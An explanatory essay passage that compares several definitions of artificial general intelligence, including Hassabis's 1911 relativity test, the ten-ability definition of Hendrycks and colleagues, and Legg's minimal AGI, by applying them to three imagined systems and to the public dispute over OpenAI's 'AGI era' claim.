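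Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (October 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen because the main pieces were available by 1911, but nobody had thought to put them together. Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time in one geometry, and mathematicians had tools for describing curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicts, which a new theory could try to explain. The wording of the task would matter, because a tester who asked for a theory in which matter curves space and time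 would have supplied the key idea and left the system only the mathematics.

Success would be very strong evidence that AI can invent, provided no later physics had slipped into the training data. Failure would show much less, because writing from before 1911 is a small part of what current models learn from, and a system trained only on that might simply be weak. If general intelligence required deriving general relativity, almost nobody would have it. Hassabis is asking about the full range of human ability, while the gap claim concerns the part that people share.

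### Four definitions and three imagined systems

Two other definitions help show what is unusual about ARC Prize's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision, speed and the storage of long-term memories. Each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories.

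Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Exceptional achievements, such as new physics or great music, belong to "full AGI". In interviews, Legg has suggested checking for AGI by running a broad set of tests, then having people look for an ordinary cognitive task that the system fails. The second stage closely resembles the evidence reading of the gap claim, but Legg adds the broad set of tests first. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg.

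The first of three imaginary systems is Block's lookup machine, extended to every task. The second, the apprentice, matches a typical adult at every cognitive task, including learning a new game or job, but never does better. The third, the forgetful prover, proves famous theorems and does every task that people can do in an hour, but it remembers nothing from one day to the next.

| Definition | Lookup machine | Apprentice | Forgetful prover |
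|---|---|---|---|
| Gap claim, all tasks | AGI | AGI if "easy" means that most people succeed | not AGI |
| Human learning efficiency | not AGI | AGI | not AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AGI | not AGI, but close | not AGI, at most 90% |
| Legg's minimal AGI | AGI | AGI | not AGI |

Of the four definitions, only the efficiency definition excludes the lookup machine, because it alone depends on how a system acquired its abilities and not just on its results. This difference matters little for the lookup machine, which can't exist, but more for a model whose developer has trained it on tasks like those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. The gap claim is the better standard on this point, because a fixed list of ten abilities is easier to train for than tasks that nobody has invented yet.

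The apprentice is a harder case. Under ARC Prize's two-in-ten rule, it has a gap, just as a typical person would. The definition in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper might exclude it too, because a typical adult may be unable to acquire every skill that some human can. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it a lower score wherever a well-educated adult does better than a typical one. The apprentice would qualify under Legg's definition, which is the most sensible result because it would be odd to deny general intelligence to a machine as capable as most people.

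All four definitions exclude the forgetful prover, but only because people can learn over days and weeks. If the gap claim covers only tasks as short as ARC Prize's, the prover has no gap and counts as AGI. It could score 100% on all three tests and still be useless by the second day of a job. Real systems partly overcome this weakness by keeping notes in files, as Frieder's did. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such substitutes, which they call "capability contortions", because one strength can hide the lack of another. That seems too strict if the notes work as well as memory, though learning a job from one's own notes is much harder than looking up the rules of a small game.

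### The "AGI era"

These differences became public in September 2026, after OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, replied in a post called *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*.

Marcus had already endorsed the ten abilities as a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029, and agreed that success at three of them would count as AGI. Two of the five, following the plot of a film and answering questions about a novel, are easy for most people. A third, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, takes some practice. Hardly anyone can do the last two, which are writing 10,000 lines of faultless code from a plain description and translating any published proof into a form that a computer can check. The list therefore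 includes tasks both inside and outside the gap, and a system could succeed at three of them without being able to cook.

ARC Prize took a position between Brockman's and Marcus's, calling Astra a step change but not AGI. All three could accept the score of 99.9% and still disagree, because each could mean something different by "AGI". Astra's scores on all ten abilities would be more relevant to the dispute than another game result. The most interesting would be its score for long-term memory, where GPT-5 had scored zero.
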